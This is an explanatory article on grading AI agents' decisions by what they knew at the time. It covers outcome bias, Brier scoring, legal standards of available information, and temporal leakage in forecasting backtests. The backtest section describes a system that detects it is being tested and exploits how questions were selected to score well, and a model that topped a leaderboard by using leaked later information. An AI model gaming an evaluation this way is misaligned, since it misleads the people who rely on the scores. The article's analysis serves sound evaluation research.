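# Judging AI decisions only by the information available when they were made

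## What does it mean to judge a decision by what was known when it was made?

To judge a decision by what was known when it was made is to assess it against the evidence available at the time and ignore whatever came to light afterwards. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, regard this idea as elementary. The result alone cannot settle how good a decision was, because a good decision can end badly and a bad one can end well. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) hold that information that arrives only after a decision has no bearing on its quality, since nobody could have used it to choose better.

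The principle applies to surgeons and investors as much as to software. Applying it has become a practical problem in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who grade an AI system's decisions usually know how things turned out, and the system may have that information too. A language model learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, which may already describe the events that an evaluator asks it to predict.

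### Decision, information set, outcome and luck

An agent is any person or AI system that acts. Its decision is the option it picked from those open to it, and its information set is everything it knew or could have obtained when it decided. The outcome is what happened next, and luck is the part of the outcome that the information set did not determine.

An evaluator can grade the decision *ex ante*, asking whether it was the right choice given the information set, or *ex post*, asking whether it worked. The labels refer to the information the evaluator uses, not to when the grading happens, so an ex ante grade can come years later if it uses nothing the agent lacked. It follows that no input to the grade may postdate the decision, and everything else here depends on that rule.

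Researchers in finance call this rule non-anticipativity. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that a valid rule for buying and selling at time *t* may depend only on information available at *t*, and that a test on historical data is invalid if it uses any later information.

That version binds the system under test. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, binds the grader as well. Piran proposes to score language models on scripted scenarios whose facts change from stage to stage, with a panel fixing the acceptable responses before any model takes the test. "Hidden facts and later outcomes cannot make a justified earlier decision inadequate," Piran writes. Ignorance is no blanket excuse, though. Where a scenario requires the system to ask a question before acting, and it acts without asking, Piran records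 a procedural failure but still does not score the system as if it had known the answer. The failure to ask was already a fault at the time, whatever the answer would have been. (How far an agent's duty to look things up extends is a harder matter, and people disagree about it.)

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI agent looks after a company's servers and must choose whether to deploy a patch, a small change to software already in use. On the evidence it has, the agent puts the chance that the patch is safe at 90%. A safe patch gains the company 10 units of value, a faulty one costs it 50, and leaving the servers alone gains and costs nothing. The expected value of deploying, which is each possible result weighted by its probability, is

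0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = +4.

Since +4 is better than 0, the agent deploys. The patch fails and the company loses 50. The gap between the expected +4 and the actual −50 is due to bad luck, and the decision was still sound. With these stakes, deploying is worthwhile whenever the chance that the patch is safe exceeds 50/60, or about 83%, and here it was 90%.

A second agent faces the same patch and the same stakes, but it has a test log in view, and the errors in the log lower the chance of safety to 40%. For this agent the expected value of deploying is

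0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 50 = 4 − 30 = −26.

It deploys anyway, and the patch fails. Both agents took the same action, and both cost the company 50 units. An evaluator who looks only at the result has to give them the same grade, while one who looks at the information each agent had passes the first and fails the second. If the second agent's patch had worked, the company would have been 10 units better off, but the decision would have been just as bad.

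A real evaluator cannot take the 90% for granted, as the example does. An agent that had read the failing log and still wrote down 90% would have done the arithmetic correctly, but with a probability the evidence didn't support. An ex ante grade therefore has to assess both whether the evidence supported the probability and whether the choice followed from the probability and the stakes. The second part is easier to check. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) studies such a check, which tests whether a language model's choices respond to probabilities and payoffs as a stated standard of good decision-making prescribes. The check requires neither a list of correct answers nor a record of the outcome. It would fail the agent that deploys when its own estimate is 40%, but on its own it would pass the agent with the unsupported 90%, because that agent's choice is consistent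 with its belief. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers in transportation, calls the first part factual competence, meaning that the decision-maker has understood the relevant data and the resulting beliefs reflect how the world works.

Evaluators of AI agents often have neither check available. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) examines agents that build machine-learning models automatically. It identifies their core limitation as the lack of an explicit way to assess a decision separately from its later results. It proposes scoring each stage separately, from preparing the data to choosing the model. It also recommends an ex post check of whether a different decision would have produced a better outcome. Applying that check to the first patch agent would correctly show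 that leaving the servers alone would have saved 50 units. An engineer tracing the cause of the failure needs to know that, but it is no reason to lower the agent's grade.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias both lead graders away from the ex ante standard. Hindsight bias is overestimating how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. Outcome bias is rating the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out. A grader with hindsight bias concludes from the failed patch that 90% was never a reasonable estimate, while a grader with outcome bias can accept the 90% and still mark the agent down because the patch failed. Baron and Hershey separated the two biases in their experiments by telling participants the probabilities, so that any remaining effect of the outcome on their ratings could not come from a changed estimate of those probabilities.

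### How a language model comes to know things

To apply the rule to a language model, an evaluator has to know what information the model had. That information can come from four sources. The first is training text, which the developer uses to set the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The weights store facts from the text, but without labels showing when or where they appeared in training. The second is the prompt, the text the model is given to respond to, which usually begins with a system prompt of standing instructions from the developer. The third is search tools, which can fetch documents while the model works. The fourth is memory, which consists of notes or past conversations that the surrounding software stores and supplies later. Search and memory can vary between users. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), where the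 company publishes the standing instructions for one of its models, users can turn web search, past chat search and memory generation on or off.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it is supposed to have seen no training text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff as June 2026 and its release date as September 1, 2026, so the model's knowledge was about two months out of date at release. The model is instructed in its system prompt to answer as a highly informed person in June 2026 would if talking to someone from the present date.

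A training cutoff applies only to a model's weights, and a system can get later information by other routes. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a notice about events in June and July 2026, when the company suspended and then restored access to two of its models because of US export controls. The notice says that these events happened after the model's training data ended, and that the model knows about them "only from this notice". An evaluator who assumed that this system knew nothing after its training cutoff would be wrong by several weeks.

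The word "supposed" in the definition also matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users where answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

### Testing on the past

Researchers have worked hardest on this problem in forecasting, because a forecast has a date and can eventually be checked against what happened. The cleanest test is to ask a system about events that have not happened yet, record its probabilities and wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but impractical for anyone who needs to evaluate models quickly, since the wait can last months or years.

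Evaluators therefore turn to the backtest, in which they ask a system to forecast, as of a past date, events whose outcomes they already know. Some researchers call this retrodiction, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) calls it retrospective forecasting. Each question has an as-of date, which is the latest date from which the system may use information, and a resolution date, when the answer became known. Suppose an evaluator working in December 2026 takes a question that resolved on October 20 and sets the as-of date at September 1. The system may use anything published up to September 1 and must forecast an outcome seven weeks later. The evaluator already has the answer and can score the forecast in seconds.

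Ye, Dineen and colleagues (*Hindcast*, 2026) built a backtest of this sort from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each settled market, they chose an as-of date, let the model read only posts written before that date in a fixed copy of public Reddit discussions, and asked for a probability. They then compared the model's forecast with what happened and with the market's price on the as-of date. That price is a crowd forecast, the probability that a prediction market or forecasting platform gives at a stated time. The comparison is fair because the bettors also had only the information available that day.

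This only works if the system has no information from after the as-of date. Evaluators call it temporal leakage when such information gets in. Kong and colleagues say it can enter through the model's weights or through the documents the model retrieves. They give the example of a trading test that is set in 2018, which a model passes with the help of economic events from after 2020. The model is then rewarded for remembering what happened, but its score is reported as a measure of foresight.

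### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first patch agent gave a probability of 0.9 that the patch was safe. The patch was not safe, so the agent's score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the patch had been safe, the score would have been (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

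By the same calculation, the second agent scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, far better than the first, although it made a much worse decision. The Brier score measures only the quality of the forecast, and the second agent's forecast was fine, but the agent ignored it when deciding.

The score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. A little algebra shows why this one succeeds. If the information set supports a probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the score to expect is

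*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second term is the uncertainty that the available information could not remove, and it is the same whatever the forecaster reports. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If 90% is the right figure for the patch, an agent that reports 90% can expect a score of 0.09, and one that reports 100% can expect 0.10.

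His own example was a set of ten rain forecasts. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range used here. After halving, the scores for the ten forecasts average 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by giving 30% every time, for an average score of 0.21. The difference between the two averages measures skill at telling wet occasions from dry ones.

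### What outcomes are still good for

A Brier score uses the outcome, so judging a single forecast by it comes close to breaking the rule. The first agent's 0.81, for example, is mostly bad luck. Over many forecasts, luck tends to average out and the forecaster's own error remains. The National Academies make the same point with poker. Experienced players take the option with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%. They lose many individual hands but come out ahead over many plays. Players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by the hand it lost.

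The number of decisions needed depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. An agent might always report a 90% chance that its patch is safe, when the true rate is 80%. This error matters because at 80% each deployment loses 2 units on average. Over ten patches this agent would average two failures, but an agent whose 90% is accurate would also have two or more about a quarter of the time, so ten patches do little to distinguish the two. Over a hundred patches the overconfident agent would average twenty failures, and the accurate one would have that many or more only about once in 500 runs. These figures assume that the patches succeed or fail independently. If a hundred patches all fail because of the same hidden fault, they provide about as much evidence as a single trial.

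Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can help in judging even a single decision. An evaluator who does not know what the agent knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a sign that the agent had reason to expect one. This sign is fallible, and it is no longer useful once the evaluator can see the agent's information directly. Baron and Hershey add that it matters most when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

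## Which information should count as available to an AI agent?

The information available to an agent includes what it could have obtained as well as what it knew, and an agent with a web browser could in principle have obtained almost anything. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much to count, and there are four main standards. The belief standard counts only what the agent took to be true. The evidence standard counts whatever the agent's evidence supported, whether or not the agent drew the conclusion. The inquiry standard adds what the agent could have found out with reasonable effort. The fact standard counts everything that was true, including things nobody could have known.

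### Belief, evidence and fact

Three of the four come from moral philosophy. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that people use "wrong" and "ought" in several senses when they talk about acting in ignorance. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense, supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe and those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. Parfit wanted to keep all these senses because people who use only some of them "may needlessly disagree".

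What someone ought to do can be different under each sense of "ought". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* describes a case from the book in which a doctor, Jill, must choose among three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best for her patient, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence points to C. If one colleague says she ought to give A and another says she ought to give C, they may be using "ought" in different senses and agree about everything else.

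A better-known version, which Donald Regan devised and Frank Jackson recast as a choice of drugs, is a harder case for the fact standard. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) presents it with Zimmerman's numbers. The patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug B is certain to cure him partially. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and on Jill's evidence each is equally likely to be the cure.

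| Option | Possible results | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill ought to give A by the fact standard. She knows for certain that B is not the best drug, yet a conscientious doctor would prescribe it. If decisions were graded against the best action in hindsight, then over many such patients, a doctor who tossed a coin between A and C would kill half the patients and score 50%, while a doctor who always chose B would score zero.

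Zimmerman concludes that Jill's real obligation is to do what has the highest expected value on her evidence. Smith thinks this argument proves too much. She imagines Harry, a doctor who knows what results his treatments might have but not how likely each one is. A reliable colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. The worst outcome of doing nothing has a value of −30, while the worst outcomes of the two treatments, which include losing the use of a hand, have values of −110 and −160. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious Harry would do nothing, although he knows that this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard. The reasoning that defeated the fact standard would then also defeat the evidence standard, in favor of a rule of minimizing the worst possible loss. That rule would in turn give way to a still less demanding one.

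Her objection is a reason not to treat any one standard as the only correct one, but it gives no reason to grade Jill by facts she lacked. Zimmerman also rejects the suggestion that Jill ought objectively to give A and subjectively to give B, arguing that she needs a single answer. An evaluator does not need a single answer and can report both.

### Where courts have drawn the line

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess force used by police during a stop "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight and without regard to the officers' motives. A police officer had seen a diabetic man hurry in and out of a convenience store and stopped the car he was in. Officers handcuffed the man, ignored explanations that he was having an insulin reaction, and left him with a broken foot and other injuries. The Court sent the case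 back for a lower court to apply the test.

The test excludes both the fact standard and the belief standard. FLETC, which trains US federal law enforcement officers, explains that Officer Connor may honestly have believed the man was a shoplifter, but that his belief is irrelevant. The test is whether a reasonable officer could have believed it. The man's friend had told Connor about the "sugar reaction", so a reasonable officer would have had that explanation to consider too.

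In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back courts should look when judging a police officer's use of force. An officer had jumped onto the doorsill of a moving car and shot the driver, and the lower courts looked only at the two seconds before the first shot. The justices unanimously rejected this restriction, holding that the inquiry "has no time limit" because earlier events that the officer knew about can make later conduct look more or less threatening. By the same reasoning, someone grading an AI agent should not consider only the last message the agent read.

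Company directors face a more demanding test because they are expected to seek out information. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. An opponent can defeat the presumption by showing that the directors were grossly negligent in failing to gather the material information reasonably available.

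That happened in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 decision published on Justia. After a two-hour meeting, the board of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, well above the market price of $38. The directors saw no documents. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had not read the agreement either. The chief financial officer, who was at the meeting, had done some calculations, but no director asked to see them. The court reasoned that if anyone had asked, he would presumably have said that they were rough and were never meant to establish the company's value.

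The directors wanted credit for what they learned in the four months after the vote. The court refused because only information reasonably available on the day of the vote could show whether it was informed. Excluding hindsight can therefore hurt the person under review as well as protect them.

Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) calls the case the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care, and doubts that a court would do so on the same facts today. The state's legislature responded by letting companies waive such damages. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* (2009), a Delaware court later warned that holding directors liable for poorly monitoring business risks, without bad faith, would let hindsight undermine the rule. Directors still have a duty to inquire, but courts hesitate to award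 damages when they breach it.

### When ignorance is the fault

An obvious weakness of the evidence standard is that an agent can deserve blame for its ignorance. An agent that never opens its test logs can always claim that nothing it had seen suggested a problem. Defenders of the standard reply that the agent made two decisions, first not to look and then to act on what it had. The evaluator should grade each decision on the information available when the agent made it, and the decision not to look can fail even if the later one passes.

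The U.S. Supreme Court judged an earlier fault separately from a later decision in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017). Deputies searching for a fugitive entered a shack without a warrant or a warning. A man who lived there was holding a BB gun, and they shot him and his companion. The lower courts considered the shooting itself reasonable but held the deputies liable for it because their unlawful entry had provoked the confrontation. The Supreme Court ruled that an earlier violation cannot make a later, reasonable use of force unreasonable, but added that the victims might still recover damages for injuries that the unlawful entry had caused.

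The Delaware court instead treated the directors' failure to ask questions as a defect in the vote itself. For AI agents, it is more useful to grade the search for information separately from the decision, since an agent that doesn't look and an agent that looks but misjudges what it sees need different repairs. Even in police cases the separation is not fully settled, because the justices in *Barnes* left open whether an officer's role in creating a dangerous situation affects whether the force that follows is reasonable.

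### What a check is worth

The reply works only if an evaluator can say when the agent ought to have looked. Decision theory offers a test, which is whether looking would have raised the expected value of the decision by more than it cost. In the patch example, deploying at 90% confidence had an expected value of +4. Suppose that the agent could also have run a check, at a cost of 1, that reveals for certain whether the patch is safe. It would then deploy the safe patches, hold back the faulty ones, and expect

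0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Deploying was defensible on the evidence the agent had seen, but skipping the check was a mistake that lost 4 units on average. It was just as much a mistake in the nine out of ten cases where the patch turned out to be fine.

The check saves 50 units whenever the patch is faulty. For an agent that would otherwise deploy, it is therefore worth 50 times the chance of a fault, or 5 units here, before subtracting the 1 unit it uses. It is worth running unless the chance of a fault is below 2%. An agent with good grounds for 99% confidence that the patch is safe would be right to skip the check, even if the patch then failed. Real checks miss some faults, but one that caught only half of the faulty patches, and never rejected a safe one, would give 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 5.5, which is better than the 4 expected from deploying without a check.

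These calculations use only the information the agent had before checking. A grader who knows that the patch failed will be tempted to value the check at the full 50 units it would have saved. The agent must also have had some reason to know that the check existed. Otherwise, a grader could invent a suitable check after every failure.

### The layers of an agent's information

When an AI agent decides to deploy the patch, a warning about it could be in any of several places. The table shows how three of the standards treat each place. Under the fact standard, the agent is answerable wherever the warning was, and even if there was no warning.

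| Where the warning was | Belief standard | Evidence standard | Inquiry standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights, but not recalled | Not known | Disputable | Known, if a reasonable effort would have brought it up |
| In the context window | Known only if the agent took it in | Known | Known |
| Dropped from the window | Known only if the belief survived | Not known, unless a summary kept it | Known, if the agent could cheaply reopen the source |
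| In stored memory, but not loaded | Not known | Disputable | Known, if a search was worth its cost |
| Behind a tool the agent did not call | Not known | Not known | Known, if the call was worth its cost |

"Known" in the last column means that the agent is responsible for lacking the information. An evaluator who grades inquiry separately faults the agent for not looking, but still grades the deployment on the information the agent had.

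The context window, the text a model can process at one time, is the easiest case to judge. If it contained a log showing the failure and the model overlooked it, the log still counts as available information, and overlooking it was the model's error.

Availability is hardest to judge for information stored in a model's weights. A model cannot reread its training text, and whether it recalls a fact may depend on the wording of the question. An evaluator can run the same model afresh to see whether the fact comes up, but asking "does this library have a known security flaw?" supplies a hint that only the investigation uncovered. It is fairer to ask what problems the model knows of in all the software that the patch touches, and to repeat the question many times.

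The information available to an agent has to include at least some of the knowledge in its weights. The Philosophers' Magazine argues that it makes little sense to ask what someone ought to do "given only" a few facts, since how much any fact matters depends on others. A promise, for instance, may not be binding if someone was forced to make it. Likewise, a failed test counts against a patch only if the test is normally reliable. An evaluator therefore needs more than a list of the documents an agent saw to judge its decision.

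Text can drop out of the context window when the software around the model cuts or summarizes older material to make room. Similarly, in *Mendez*, someone announced at a briefing before the search that a man lived in the backyard with a pregnant woman. One deputy heard it, and the other testified that he did not remember it. Under the belief standard, the two deputies had different information, but a reasonable officer at the briefing would have remembered the announcement. For an AI agent, whether the lost text counts as available depends on whether the evaluator is judging the model alone or the whole system. The model is not responsible for text that another program deleted, but the deletion is a failure of the system as a whole.

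It is fair to expect an agent to search its stored memory when something in the task suggests a relevant note, but unfair to judge it as if it already had every old conversation in mind. A tool the agent didn't call is like Trans Union's chief financial officer, who had information that the board could have obtained by asking. If the agent had permission to use the tool and enough time, whether the tool's information counts as available depends on the value of checking.

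### Matching the standard to the purpose

Someone assigning blame has good reason to use the inquiry standard, because the evidence standard alone excuses an agent that never looks for information, and the fact standard punishes bad luck. Blaming agents by the fact standard also changes how they act beforehand. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. A physician can offer two ordinary treatments, with an average value to patients of 6, or add an experimental one that raises the average to 6.5. Adding it also raises the average achievable with perfect hindsight from 8 to 10, so her average shortfall grows from 2 to 3.5. If criticism for each unit of shortfall outweighs, for her, a third of a unit of value to patients, she does better to leave the experimental treatment out, even though her patients then do worse on average.

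The physician Cheung and Wang describe is open to blame partly because she cannot prove everything she knew. A complete log of an AI agent's inputs would remove much of that difficulty, but it would not record what the model drew from its weights.

What counts as available should be different when the goal is to measure capability. To compare how well two models reason, an evaluator should give both the same evidence and grade how they use it. A model can then lose marks for failing to recall something from training, even if nobody would blame it, because recall is part of the ability being tested. If the ability is research, the evaluator also has to supply the tools and grade the model's searching.

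Judging by outcomes is less of a problem in training than in assigning blame. If a developer rewards an agent with its actual gains and losses over many patches, luck averages out, and an agent that runs the check averages 8 per patch, compared with 4 for one that doesn't. If the developer applied the evidence standard only to the decision to deploy, both agents would get full marks and would have no reason to check. But it would be a mistake to train the agent to copy whichever action turned out best. Among cases with identical evidence, deploying turned out best in 90% and holding back in 10%. An agent that learned to choose randomly between them in those proportions would average 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is worse than always deploying.

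A company deciding whether to put an agent in charge of its servers needs to know how the whole system will perform, regardless of who or what is at fault when it fails. A model that reasons flawlessly about its input is still a poor choice if the surrounding software keeps deleting failed tests from that input.

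## How do later events leak into a test built on past questions?

In a backtest, the evaluator builds the system's information set by choosing an as-of date, a list of questions and a way to search for documents. Later events can get in through both the questions and the search. The evaluator picks the questions after learning the answers, and the search engine runs in the present. (Later events can also be in the model's weights, since published knowledge cutoffs are unreliable, but detecting them there takes different methods.)

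### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose a test run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A system that can detect that it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes" without any information about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before then. Paleka and colleagues point out that the question still looks excellent to the evaluator, who knows that the answer is no.

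The same flaw arises whenever a question can resolve early with one answer but must wait until a deadline to resolve with the other. Halawi and colleagues published a benchmark in 2024 whose questions had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could resolve "yes" at any time but could not resolve "no" until 2036, so a question like this could only be in the benchmark if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the benchmark's questions had resolved early in this way. They also found that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial to answer for someone who knew that all of them had resolved by August 2024.

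These questions penalize honest forecasters. A forecaster who gives such an event a 40% chance of happening by 2036 gets a Brier score of 0.36 when it happens early, while one who answers 100% whenever the deadline is far away gets a perfect 0. Paleka and colleagues do not show that existing systems use this trick, but they argue that an evaluator cannot rule it out from the score.

Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For example, a question opened in November 2021 asked whether another state would join NATO before 2024, and it resolved as yes in April 2023. An evaluator should not have used it in summer 2023, but could use it from January 2024, when a "no" would also have been certain. By the same rule, the question about the Queen became usable in 2026. But the rule removes many questions, especially those about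 the distant future.

### Questions written from later news

Forecasting platforms supply only a limited number of questions, so some researchers have language models write more from news articles published after the as-of date. But newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may report that schools are closing in Nevada this week, while hardly any will report that schools in Washington are staying open. Some reasonable questions never get written. If a company shut down in early 2025, a forecaster in 2024 could sensibly have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. Few articles mention the company after it closes, so a model that writes questions from articles is unlikely to write that one.

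Questions written this way also contain details that nobody would have thought of beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Without hindsight, the right forecast is close to zero. But a forecaster who suspects that the question came from a news story should answer yes, because nobody would have had a reason to ask it otherwise. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call that judgment subjective.

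For a more objective test, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions in the dataset and tested it on the later ones without giving it any documents. It could not have learned the outcomes in training, and they balanced the data so that always answering "yes" would be right only half the time. The model still got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, and up to 80% of the four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. On questions that people had written for the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. Most of its success on the news questions must therefore have come from how they were written. When Paleka and colleagues produced their own four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, the accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate for guessing.

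Some researchers add altered copies of each question that have the opposite answer. This makes "yes" a less reliable guess, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions were still too specific.

Sometimes the question contains the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had a language model use about 248,000 news articles to write questions with short answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. They told the model not to give the answers away, yet over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word, in the background information or elsewhere. A second model removed about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting questions, and a search for the exact answer text caught the rest. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned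 to look for the answer in the question. Training on questions without the leaks improved its forecasting.

Late reporting can also leak answers. If a newspaper reports in July on a discovery announced in May, a question based on the article will seem to resolve in July. A system with an as-of date in June can then find the answer in articles from May, even though every date filter is working correctly. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web access look for the earliest date each answer was known, and dropped the questions whose answers had come too early.

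### What date filters let through

Most evaluators who let a system search the web during a backtest rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* audits these filters on Google and DuckDuckGo. The researchers took 393 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025 and used the day each question opened as its as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. With these queries, the researchers fetched 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. They found information from after the as-of date in 33.2% of the Google pages and 34.5% of the DuckDuckGo pages.

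Some of that information was harmless. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each page from 0 to 4 by how much its later information would help a forecaster. The examples in the table come from the scoring instructions, which use an imaginary question about whether two countries will ratify a treaty. Each percentage is the share of questions for which the search returned at least one page with that score or higher.

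| Score | Later information on the page | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | A copyright notice for 2024 | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | One country joined a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major clue | One country's parliament introduced a ratification bill | 71.0% | 81.2% |
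| 4 | The answer | An official registry settles the matter for both countries | 41.0% | 54.8% |

With 100 pages per question, even rare leaks affect many questions. If each page independently had a 0.5% chance of revealing the answer, about 39% of questions would have at least one leaking page. A system that reads only five pages per question would encounter fewer leaks than the table suggests, unless leaking pages tend to rank near the top.

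Leaks were more common for older questions. Around 47% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025. This difference is consistent with pages gathering new material over time.

### How later information gets onto an old page

The researchers describe four ways this happens. The simplest is that someone updates a page after publishing it. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, the search returned a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. Live data has the same effect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, describes a search about shares in the company Tapestry with a cutoff of July 21, 2024. The search tool returned the share price from July 2025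 because the page had a live price display.

Even if nobody changes an article, the material around it can change. The search on North Korean missiles also returned a 2016 article that contained no later information, but the list of related articles beside it included one that described a missile launch in December 2023.

A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war. The researchers never gave this kind of evidence a score above 3, because an omission does not prove that nothing happened.

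Finally, the date on a page may be wrong. For the NATO question, the search returned a page that was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. An evaluator who checked every page's stated date would still have accepted this one. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects AI forecasts, uses 17.4 million news articles from an archive covering June 2024 to September 2025, but their stated publication dates run from 1995 to 2029. The study therefore dates each article by when the archive's software captured it.

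Later events can also leak in through databases whose records have been revised. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a test that simulates trading in 2000 could use numbers that no investor had at the time.

### What the leaks do to a score

To test whether the leaks mattered, the search audit had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model answered each question several times, with different sets of pages that Google had returned. Without any pages, its mean Brier score was 0.244. With only the clean pages it was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. With only the pages that scored 3 or 4, about five per question, it was 0.108. The median with these pages was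 0.014, so on a typical question the forecast was within about 12 percentage points of the truth. Most of the mean came from a minority of questions with large errors.

This shows how much a model can gain from leaked pages, but not how much an ordinary backtest is inflated. The researchers included only questions for which Google had returned a page containing the answer, and 59% of the questions in the full audit had no such page. They also gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of clean ones.

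Another weakness is that the same model scored the pages and made the forecasts. It was also given the correct answer when scoring. A page that it misread as supporting that answer could have received a high score, and the same misreading would then have improved its forecast. Human annotators scored 134 of the pages and agreed with the model on 76% of them, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same. This makes the scores more credible but doesn't rule out the problem.

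The clean pages may also be an unfairly weak comparison. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 64 prediction markets that were still open, so no page could have contained the outcome. The mean Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. This shows that legitimate search can help a great deal, although these markets closed within days, when fresh news is especially useful. In the audit, the pages most relevant to a question may have been the most likely to be updated. If so, removing every updated page also removed the best evidence.

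The effect of leaks can be very small. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of search results leaked in its backtest, and removing everything a checking model had flagged changed the mean Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when the same report tried gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model on another set of questions, it got the best score of any model, 0.1076, which turned out to be "a mirage" because about 17% of its news searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Some models find and use leaks better than others, so a leaky test can rank the wrong model first. The search audit also used gpt-oss-120b for its forecasts, so other models might have gained less from the leaked pages.

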